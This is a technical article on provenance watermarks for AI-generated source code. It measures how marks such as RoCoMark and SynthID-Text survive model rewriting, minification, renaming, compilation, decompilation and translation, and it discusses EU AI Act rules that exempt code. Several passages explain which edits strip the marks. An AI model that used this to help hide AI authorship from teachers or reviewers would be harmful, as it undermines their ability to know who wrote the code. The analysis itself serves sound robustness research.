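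RoCoMark only slightly outperformed older marks when MiMo-V2.5-Pro rewrote the code. Its AUROC was 0.741, compared with 0.718 for RoSeMary and 0.695 for SrcMarker. RoCoMark scored 0.706 after its first stage of training, which included no rewrites by a model, so training on real rewrites recovered only about an eighth of the AUROC lost to rewriting. The mismatch that the RoCoMark team identified therefore explains some of the loss, but most of it has another cause.

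Averages over several prompts also overstate how well the mark survives, because an attacker can use the strongest prompt. In a test of the first-stage version, 57% of messages stayed fully readable after the mildest prompt and 31% after the strongest.

### Errors, false alarms and missing attacks

RoCoMark counted only rewrites that passed checks of syntax, interface and function. This is the right choice for measuring successful removal, because a broken program is no use to an attacker. The RoSeMary and SWaRL results and Choi and colleagues' rewriting test include no such check, so some of the rewritten programs in their figures may not have worked.

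When the attacker, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, rewrote marked functions, RoCoMark detected 46.4% of them and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked benchmark solutions. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 functions were marked and rewritten and the other 900 were unmarked, nearly half of the flagged functions would be unmarked.

A four-bit message can't do much better, because a random guess matches it once in 16 tries. RoSeMary's C++ and Java tests accepted a match on at least three of the four bits, which raises the chance of a random match to 5 in 16. The measured false-positive rate was 30%, about what guessing would give. At that setting, the detector caught 66% of the rewritten C++ programs and 54% of the Java ones.

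The false-positive rate for a particular message can also be much higher than the average across messages. Choi and colleagues built a Python version of SrcMarker and found a false-positive rate of 6.25% on average but 27.6% for the worst message. A company that put the same four-bit message in all its code would need to know the rate for that message.

Checking several functions together makes the mark easier to detect. At 75.3% bit accuracy, an owner would need about 16 functions carrying the same message to reach an average z-score of 4, assuming unmarked code matches each bit half the time. This might work for a stolen project, but a homework exercise rarely contains that many functions.

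The rewriting models had no information about how RoCoMark works. RoSeMary was tested against an informed attacker, who trained a copy of the system with different settings and used it to add a second mark. The original mark's AUROC fell to 0.72, about the same as after rewriting. None of these tests used an obfuscator or a minifier. RoCoMark's AUROC was still around 0.90 after half of the variables were renamed, but a minifier would rename nearly all of them and change other constructs too.

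### Why a mark closer to meaning holds less

To withstand rewriting, a detector has to ignore differences between equivalent programs. But a marked function and its unmarked original are also equivalent, so if RoCoMark's training succeeded completely, CodeT5 would produce the same numbers for both and the decoder could not recover the mark. The system has to detect its own changes to names and loops while ignoring the same kinds of changes made by the rewriter. This probably explains why more training helped so little, with no further gain from the third round of improvement.

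A designer can put the mark in something that rewriters change less often, but there are fewer such things to choose from. For `count_over`, the options look roughly like this:

| Where the mark is | Free choices | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Thousands | Renaming |
| The three pairs of equivalent forms | 8 combinations, or 3 bits | Normalisation |
| Algorithm: loop, `sum`, or sorting | About 3, or 1.6 bits | A rewrite with another algorithm |
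| Results | None | No semantics-preserving transformation |

A mark in the choice of algorithm would survive renaming and normalisation, but it would also appear in code by people who had never used the model. Even if all three algorithms were equally common, a third of independent solutions would match by chance, and an owner would need matches in seven such functions to bring the probability of coincidence below 1 in 1,000. In practice most programmers would write the loop, so finding it would be almost no evidence that the code came from the model.

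Longer messages use up the available choices faster. On untouched MBPP code, RoSeMary's bit accuracy fell from 99.2% for two-bit messages to 82.0% for eight-bit ones, and RoCoMark's fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The RoCoMark paper reports no results for this test on rewritten code. About 80% of CLASP's bits survived rewriting by GPT-4o, but recovering them required comparing the code with a stored original.

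One of the RoCoMark team's own examples shows how a rewriting model's habits could be mistaken for a surviving mark. RoCoMark marked a function that adds up the even numbers at even positions in a list, partly by turning its `for` loop into a `while` loop. All four bits survived when DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote the code, which the team credits to the link between the mark and the program's logic. However, SrcMarker and RoSeMary had left the `for` loop in their versions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned those into `while` loops too, so it might have done the same to unmarked code. The false-positive tests used only the original solutions, so they don't measure how often unmarked code would look marked after the same model had rewritten it.

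## Compiling, decompiling and translating marked code

Developers also transform generated code whenever they compile it, usually without thinking about marks. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions and drops most of what only human readers need, including much of what carries a token-sampling mark. A decompiler turns the instructions back into source code, but it generates names and constructs by its own rules, so it doesn't restore the mark.

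### `count_over` through a compiler

Here is the function in C, a language that developers normally compile:

```c
int count_over(double *values, int n, double limit) {
    /* count the readings above the limit */
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit)
            total += 1;
    }
    return total;
}
```

An optimising compiler discards the comment and the layout, and it replaces local names with places in the processor or in memory. It normally produces the same instructions for `total += 1` as for the longer form, and for a `for` loop as for an equivalent `while` loop. It may also rearrange the loop. A decompiler might then produce this:

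```c
int count_over(double *a1, int a2, double a3) {
    int v3 = 0;
    if (a2 > 0) {
        double *v4 = a1 + a2;
        do {
            if (*a1 > a3)
                ++v3;
            ++a1;
        } while (a1 != v4);
    }
    return v3;
}
```

Only two of the original's 49 four-token runs remain, both around the function's name. The compiler keeps that name because other files may need to call the function. Developers often strip such names from a finished program, which removes the last two runs.

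Sometimes the compiler removes even the loop. *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) shows a function that counts down from 3 to 1, changing a number at each step according to whether the counter is odd or even. The compiler copies the function into the main program, writes out the three rounds and works out each test in advance, leaving only the steps to subtract 1, add 4 and subtract 1.

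Compilation usually preserves other features of the code. A version of `count_over` that sorts the list first will still sort it. Calls to outside libraries keep their names if the program loads those libraries when it runs. Text that the program prints is stored in the compiled file, so someone could extract a marked help message and give it to the detector, although `count_over` itself prints nothing.

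Python's own compiler discards much less. It produces bytecode for the Python interpreter, and this bytecode normally keeps the names of functions, parameters and local variables. It also uses different instructions for `total += 1` and `total = total + 1`. A decompiler that supports the right version of Python could therefore recover all 26 tokens of the Python function, and so every run of four tokens. Only the comment and the original spacing would be missing.

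### Why the detector can't read a binary

A token-sampling detector needs the tokens that the model chose, but a binary (a compiled program) contains machine instructions. Someone could print the instructions as text and split that into tokens, but the compiler chose the instructions without the key, so the share of green tokens would be about what we'd expect by chance. The same applies to `v3` and the `do` loop in the decompiled function, which the decompiler also chose without the key.

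A better decompiler couldn't recover differences that the compiler has normalised away. If two versions of a function compile to the same binary, the binary doesn't show which one the model wrote, so a transformation mark stored in that choice is lost too.

No provenance mark published in 2025 or 2026 seems to be detectable in compiled AI-generated code. Recent schemes such as *MATRIX* and the one by Choi and colleagues mark source code.

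### Ownership marks added after compilation

A software owner can avoid the problem by marking the program after compiling it, but an AI company usually can't, because it hands over source code that the user compiles later.

Monden, Matsumoto and colleagues (2000), in *A Digital Watermarking Method for Java Class Files*, describe a mark of this kind for compiled Java:

1. The owner adds a dummy method to the source code, with a call to it behind a condition that is never true.
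2. The owner compiles the program.
3. A tool overwrites numbers and operations in the dummy method with the bits of a copyright notice. Addition, for example, can become any of eight operations without making the file invalid, so the choice stores three bits.

To read the mark, another tool decodes every method in the same way. Only the dummy method produces a readable message.

Monden and colleagues tested 23 marks in ten compiled files, using existing methods in place of dummy ones for simplicity. All 23 survived an obfuscator. The researchers then tried to decompile the files and compile them again. The decompiler failed on five files, and the other five needed manual corrections before they would compile. Five of the eight marks in the corrected files survived.

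The same group's English conference paper, *A practical method for watermarking Java programs*, reports that 20 of 23 marks survived. That figure fits the journal paper's results only if it includes the 15 marks in files that the decompiler couldn't process. In the files it could process, five of eight marks survived, which is a better guide to how well marks survive decompilation, although the sample is tiny.

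These marks probably survived because a decompiler has to reproduce a method's numbers and arithmetic, and it can't easily detect that the method never runs. Optimisers are a greater threat. ProGuard removed most of the dummy-method marks in Hamilton and Danicic's tests.

A mark in compiled code can also depend too closely on the exact instructions. SandMark's control-flow subgraph does, according to Collberg, Huntwork and colleagues (2004), in *Graph Theoretic Software Watermarks*. Its reader calculates a keyed checksum of the instructions in each block and counts the block as labelled if the last two bits are zero. A block whose instructions have changed therefore has only a one in four chance of still counting. If recompiling changes a share q of the blocks in a marked method, the expected share that still count is

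```
(1 − q) + q/4  =  1 − 0.75q
```

The reader accepts a method as part of the mark when at least 60% of its blocks are labelled, and rejects it below 40%. Between those limits, it tries both including and excluding the method. On average, a method drops below 60% once 53% of its blocks have changed, and below 40% once 80% have changed. A different compiler could easily change that many blocks.

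### Translation between programming languages

Translating code means choosing nearly every token again. The C version of `count_over` keeps the Python version's algorithm and most of its names, but contains none of its 23 four-token runs. The longest runs they share are `total = 0` and `total += 1`. Translation can also weaken marks in ordinary prose. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues) tested three such marks with two models and found that they did not consistently survive translation into other human languages.

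In *From compile to decompile*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested translation and compilation on marked C++ code. Their method, DeMark, compiles a program, decompiles it and uses a language model to tidy the result. For comparison, they either refactored the code with edits like those of Suresh and colleagues or had the same language model translate it into Python, Java or C# and back into C++.

Llama-3.1-8B and StarCoder2-15B generated solutions to 161 programming problems with each of three marks: the green-list method, Unigram (which uses one fixed green list) and SWEET. The table shows AUROC and, in brackets, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate below 10%.

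| Model | Change | Green list | Unigram | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.945 (89%) | 0.575 (17%) | 0.980 (96%) |
| Llama | Refactored | 0.778 (28%) | 0.445 (1%) | 0.826 (48%) |
| Llama | To Python and back | 0.757 (23%) | 0.457 (1%) | 0.869 (63%) |
| Llama | To Java and back | 0.767 (30%) | 0.414 (0%) | 0.872 (65%) |
| Llama | To C# and back | 0.788 (32%) | 0.428 (0%) | 0.879 (70%) |
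| Llama | DeMark | 0.660 (14%) | 0.259 (0%) | 0.800 (48%) |
| StarCoder2 | None | 0.985 (96%) | 0.930 (80%) | 0.970 (94%) |
| StarCoder2 | Refactored | 0.772 (18%) | 0.769 (21%) | 0.809 (47%) |
| StarCoder2 | DeMark | 0.821 (16%) | 0.752 (18%) | 0.624 (24%) |

Huang and colleagues highlight a 54.96% fall in AUROC for Unigram, from 0.575 to 0.259, with Llama, where the mark was barely detectable before the transformation. The lower figure is further from chance than the original, although they describe it as close to random guessing. Marked programs scored lower than unmarked ones about three times in four, so a detector that flagged unusually low scores would have had an AUROC of 0.741. The tidied code may have used many tokens that were red under that one key. With StarCoder2, where Unigram worked well beforehand, the fall was 19%.

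Huang and colleagues conclude that a mark survives translation better when the two languages have similar syntax. C# and Java resemble C++ more than Python does, and the green-list and SWEET results follow that order. But the differences in AUROC are at most 0.031, and Unigram's results show the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues also tested the code only after translating it back to C++, which can restore sequences that any C++ programmer would write, so a one-way translation would probably damage the mark more.

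It's also unclear how much of DeMark's effect comes from compiling. The language model's rewriting could weaken a mark by itself, and Huang and colleagues didn't test the stages separately. They used no compiler optimisation for the main results. With Llama, higher optimisation settings hardly changed AUROC, which stayed between 0.650 and 0.664 for the green-list method and between 0.785 and 0.800 for SWEET. True-positive rates fell somewhat more, from 14% to 7% for the green-list method and from 48% to 38% for SWEET. Huang and colleagues suggest that the language model's tidying removed most of the differences between settings.

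DeMark left more signal than the minifiers in *Disappearing Ink*, which is surprising because a compiler discards more than a minifier. Printed text may explain part of the difference, since the program's messages in the paper's worked example appear word for word in the final version. The difference could also arise if the unmarked code didn't go through the same steps as the marked code, which the paper doesn't specify.

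The worked example also shows that DeMark doesn't always preserve behaviour. The original function returns true if every number in a list is below a limit, but the final version returns true if every number is above it. The language model probably relied on the program's message, which wrongly reads "greater than".

The paper measures quality by the share of programs that compile, which would not reveal such errors. The share rose from between 15% and 50% before any changes to between 78% and 93% after DeMark. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to the language model repairing faults such as misplaced header files. But a program that doesn't compile has no binary to decompile, and they don't explain how those programs went through the process.

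### Coding style in binaries

Compilation doesn't remove every trace of who wrote a program. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) identified programmers from compiled C++ solutions to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Each programmer had solved the same nine problems. The researchers disassembled and decompiled the binaries, reduced about 705,000 features to 53, and trained a classifier on eight programs by each person. They then tested whether it could identify who wrote the ninth.

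Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar data and got much lower accuracy.

| Number of programmers | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 82% |
| 50 | Not reported | 73% |
| 100 | 96% | 63% |
| 300 | 89% | Not reported |
| 600 | 83% | Not reported |

They traced part of the original method's success to a disassembler that treated everything in the file as instructions, including stored text and tables of names. Of the 33 important features they examined from this tool, 29 came from such data. Some came from the source file's name, which contained the author's username and had been stored in the binary by the compiler. The last column below shows the accuracy when this disassembler read only the code.

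| Compiler optimisation | Original, 100 programmers | Replication, 20 programmers | Replication, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| Level 1 | 93% | 81% | 57% |
| Level 2 | 89% | 79% | 54% |
| Level 3 | 89% | 80% | 54% |

Guessing among 20 people would be right 5% of the time, so some style survives even at the highest optimisation level. Caliskan and colleagues also reached 88% accuracy among 100 programmers after obfuscating the binaries, using a classifier trained on obfuscated samples. Stripping the names from the binaries lowered their accuracy to about 72%.

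The decompiled code looked very different from the original. A 70-line program typically became about 900 lines, and the average similarity between the two sets of style features was only 0.35, where 1 means identical. But a classifier trained on the decompiled versions predicted the original features with a similarity of 0.81. These features mostly describe how often a program uses certain words and constructs, so they can't supply the token at each position, which a token-sampling detector requires.

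The green-list method also doesn't give a model a consistent style, because the key may make a construct more likely in one line and less likely in the next. Unigram's fixed list could create a steady preference for certain library functions, for example, and a little of that preference might survive compilation.

If an AI model has a recognisable style, a classifier might learn to spot it in binaries without a key. The classifier would need compiled samples from the model, and it would recognise the model's output equally well with or without a mark. It could also flag people who write in a similar way. Caliskan and colleagues' basic classifier always picks one of the candidates it knows, even when someone else wrote the program. They added a confidence threshold to reject unknown authors. At the best threshold, the classifier made the right decision for about 90% of 1,800 programs, half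 of them by unknown authors. That may be enough to give an investigator a lead, but it would be weak evidence for accusing a particular person.

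## Claude's text watermark and the European exemption for source code

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a token-sampling watermark for a tool that many programmers use every day. Anthropic describes it as a version of Google's SynthID-Text. In *Disappearing Ink*, SynthID-Text performed close to chance after an ordinary minifier had processed the code. Anthropic added the watermark to comply with a European law, but the European Commission's guidelines on that law exempt source code.

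### Tournament sampling

Dathathri and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Like the green-list method, it uses a key and the preceding tokens to favour some tokens over others. It draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them, instead of adding to the model's scores.

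Suppose a model is about to name the counter in `count_over`. It gives `total` a probability of 50%, `count` 30% and `hits` 20%. A tournament with two rounds would work like this:

1. Feed the key and the last few tokens into a random number generator, which gives every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
2. Draw four candidates from the model's probabilities. Say they are `total`, `count`, `total` and `hits`.
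3. In the first round, `total` meets `count`, and the other `total` meets `hits`. The token with the higher first-round score wins each match, and a coin toss settles ties. Here `count` and `hits` go through.
4. In the second round, `hits` beats `count` on the second-round scores, so the model writes `hits`.

The table shows the scores in this example and how they change each name's chance of winning.

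| Name | Model's probability | Score, round 1 | Chance after round 1 | Score, round 2 | Chance after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | 50% | 0 | 25% | 1 | 36.25% |
| `count` | 30% | 1 | 45% | 0 | 20.25% |
| `hits` | 20% | 1 | 30% | 1 | 43.5% |

If a token has probability p and score g, one round changes its probability to

```
p × (1 + g − G)
```

where G is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at that point. In the first round G is 0.5, so `hits` rises from 20% to 30%.

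If the preceding tokens were different, the scores might favour `total` or `count`. Averaged over all possible keys, each name keeps the probability the model gave it, so the mark has no general bias towards particular words. This is why Anthropic says the mark doesn't affect quality. The company also cites a test in which Google marked part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the test covered about 20 million responses.

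Hamamoto gives the default number of rounds as 30. Running 30 rounds would mean drawing more than a billion candidates for every token, so software applies the formula 30 times instead.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the scores of the tokens that are there. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In marked text, the average first-round score at a position depends on how many real alternatives the model had:

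```
0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σp²)
```

For the counter's name this gives 0.655. For `values` after `for value in`, which has a probability of 99%, it gives 0.505, close to the score for unmarked text. Using first-round scores alone, a detector would need about 170 choices like the counter's name to reach a z-score of 4, or about 160,000 like `values`. More rounds give the detector more evidence, but only where the model had a choice of tokens.

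The sample configuration in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* uses runs of five tokens, so the first four determine the scores of the fifth. As with other N-gram marks, changing any of those four spoils the fifth token's contribution to the watermark.

Hugging Face says each configuration needs its own trained detector. A detector trained mainly on prose may therefore be poorly calibrated for code, where marked text scores lower on average.

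### Comments, names and complete rewrites

Anthropic says that code generally contains less of the watermark than other text because code often has to be exact. Where a different term would break the program, the watermark isn't applied. The published method doesn't need a special rule for code to do this, since nearly all the candidates in the tournament at those points are the same token.

Anthropic says the watermark can be used where the choice between terms is arbitrary, and gives comments as its example. Variable names seem to qualify too, though Anthropic doesn't mention them. The company adds that the watermark has a negligible effect on the code itself, which means the working parts of a program may carry very little evidence of where they came from.

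Anthropic hasn't published tests of how stripping comments or renaming variables affects the watermark in code. The following is an inference from SynthID-Text's published design and assumes that Claude's version also uses four preceding tokens. Anthropic says only that it uses "a few words that come before".

With its comment included, `count_over` has 33 tokens and 29 runs of five.

| Change | Runs of five left |
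|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Comment deleted | 18 |
| All names changed, comment kept | 5 |
| Both | 0 |

Deleting the comment removes its seven tokens from the count. It also affects the next four tokens, because the detector now reads different tokens before them. One of those four is `total`, the counter's name, which comes straight after the words "readings above the limit". Deleting a comment can therefore destroy the evidence in an unchanged name.

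Renaming alone leaves five runs, and the token scored in each is a word in the comment. Renaming and removing the comment together leave nothing for the detector to score in this function. A longer program would keep some runs of library names and fixed syntax, but the model had almost no choice about many of those tokens. I therefore expect that stripping the comments and renaming everything would remove most of Claude's mark from ordinary code, and a minifier does both in one pass.

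Neither change affects a mark in text that the program displays, such as a long help message.

Anthropic accepts that editing can remove the watermark. Light editing probably won't remove it completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will. The company argues that it's then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument may be fair for an essay, but it is less convincing for code, because an automatic tool can replace every name in a program in seconds and leave the model's algorithm, structure and any bugs unchanged.

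The mark can also appear in code that a person wrote. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original. By the same reasoning, if a programmer asks Claude to translate their own Python program into C, the C version could carry the mark. If Claude only cleaned up the program lightly, it probably wouldn't add enough new tokens for the mark to be detected. The detector can't tell heavy editing from original writing, so a positive result on a program doesn't show that Claude designed it.

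### Where the marks are in use

By November 2026, the text watermark covered most current Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, four Opus models from 4.7 to 5.5, three Sonnet models from 4.6 to 5.5, and Haiku 5.5. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still lacked the watermark on Anthropic's own products, its cloud partners' services or both. Anthropic was adding marks to older models ahead of a legal deadline on 2 December.

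The mark applies worldwide, because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It also covers the API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. However, Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature, as many do for code, or two related settings.

In August Anthropic promised a detection API "soon", but by November it existed only as a private preview. Anthropic offers it to eligible organisations such as regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and to businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) pointed out on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people can't test for the mark. A programmer, for example, has no public tool to check whether a colleague's file contains it.

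Google watermarks text from the Gemini API, Google AI Studio and the programming tool Antigravity, according to a reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on its developer forum. The reply corrected the same person's earlier statement to a game developer that text from the API had no watermark. None of the replies mentions source code, and another developer who asked whether the mark also applies to JSON, a structured data format, got no direct answer. Google has no public tool for checking text from its hosted models.

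OpenAI followed in October with a mark called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it applies to eligible output from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in the European Union, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. The headline of *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) also mentions code. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the system as text watermarking and the technology as early, with "significant limitations". The inclusion of Codex suggests that some code will carry the mark, but it doesn't show how much of the signal is in the program rather than in the explanation around it.

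OpenAI has at least released figures on how editing affects detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Renaming everything in `count_over` changes 38% of its tokens. The figures aren't for source code, where the mark would probably be weaker even before editing, so detection after thorough renaming could well be worse. OpenAI also limits text checking to organisations it approves, according to its *Content provenance*. Its public tool covers only images and audio.

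### What Article 50(2) requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

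The law requires technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe watermarks. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

The *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (December 2025) reportedly listed software code among the unresolved technical questions. Point 68 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) places source code outside the duty.

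The guidelines define source code as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that is meant for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. Such content counts as source code even though it consists of ordinary characters. The exemption also covers database queries, configuration files and software libraries. It "may also include" comments in ordinary language if they form an integral part of the code.

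"May" leaves some doubt about comments. A one-line note above a loop is clearly part of the program, but a long essay pasted into a comment might not be. An explanation Claude writes below a function in a chat is ordinary text, and the exemption doesn't obviously cover it, so a single reply can contain code that needs no mark and text that does. Web pages are also hard to classify, because HTML is a markup language but an article written in it is text for people to read.

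In point 67, the Commission bases the exemption on the aim of Article 50(2), which is to help people recognise AI-generated content and so reduce deception and manipulation. It says the duty doesn't target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people aren't meant to perceive, interpret, verify or act on. This reason doesn't depend on how easily someone can remove a mark from code. The Commission discusses technical feasibility separately, in the points on how good a marking method has to be.

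The Commission's reason for exempting code would apply even if a perfect mark existed. If the Commission had exempted code because the marks are fragile, a more durable method could bring code back within the duty.

The reasoning fits some code better than other code. People rarely look at a minified script on a website, and a configuration file seems unlikely to mislead a voter. But programmers read and check source code, and a teacher marking homework has reason to care who wrote it. The Commission's definition is based on the purpose of code, which is to run on a computer, and gives little weight to the people who read it first.

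The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Until it does, companies can reasonably rely on the exemption. They can still choose to mark code, and Anthropic already goes beyond the guidelines in other ways. For example, the guidelines list AI translations of text among the minor alterations that need no mark, but Claude's translations carry one.

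The exemption mainly removes the legal incentive to make marks in source code durable. For content within the duty, the guidelines define robustness as accurate identification after both common alterations and deliberate attacks. Companies have no such standard to meet for source code. If Claude's mark disappears from every program that passes through a minifier, Anthropic has not broken Article 50(2) as the Commission reads it. The company may still want a durable mark in code for its own reasons.

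### Records kept outside the code

A company or a programming team can also record where code came from without hiding anything in it. The guidelines mention metadata, logging and fingerprints (short values calculated from the content) as possible methods alongside watermarks. A draft of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* allowed providers to rely on logs or fingerprints where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable, for example in text.

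The simplest record of AI authorship is a note in the version history. Programmers usually save their work as a series of commits, each with a short message, and the message can state that an AI model wrote the change. Renaming every variable later won't alter that message. But copying a function into another project doesn't copy the note, because the note is stored in the original project's history. The note is also only as reliable as the person or tool that wrote it.

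Signed metadata is harder to forge. When Claude produces an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a cryptographically signed statement that Claude made or processed the file. The credential uses the open C2PA standard, and anyone can check it with a free tool. The file types Anthropic names are image formats, including PNG and JPG, not ordinary source files.

A company could sign source files in a similar way, but copying and pasting the text would still lose the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that even image metadata can be stripped or lost when people upload and download files. A signature also normally covers a file's exact contents, so a transformation that renames even one variable stops it from matching.

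If an AI company keeps generation logs, which are copies of everything its model writes, it can search them for a suspect program even if someone has copied the code elsewhere. The search has to tolerate changes, because a plain fingerprint such as a hash would no longer match after the smallest edit.

Although normalisation destroys transformation marks, it is useful here because the company can normalise both the suspect program and its stored copies before comparing them. After minification, for instance, the original `count_over` and the renamed version are identical except for the function's own name. The version that uses `sum` would still look different, and a complete rewrite by another model would be even harder to match.

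| Evidence | After renaming or minifying | After copying the code elsewhere | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-sampling mark | Mostly or entirely lost | Goes with the code | Whoever has access to the detector |
| Commit note | Unchanged | Left behind | Anyone with the project's history |
| Signed metadata | Intact, but no longer matches the file | Usually left behind | Anyone with a checking tool |
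| Generation log | Unchanged, but needs a tolerant search | Stays with the AI company | The AI company |

Logs raise privacy problems that a watermark avoids, since a full log would hold large amounts of customers' private code. The European Commission also says that marking and detection shouldn't involve processing information about who created the content. For short functions, a match in a log is weak evidence that a model wrote the code, because thousands of people have probably written something very close to `count_over`, and some will have done so without a model.
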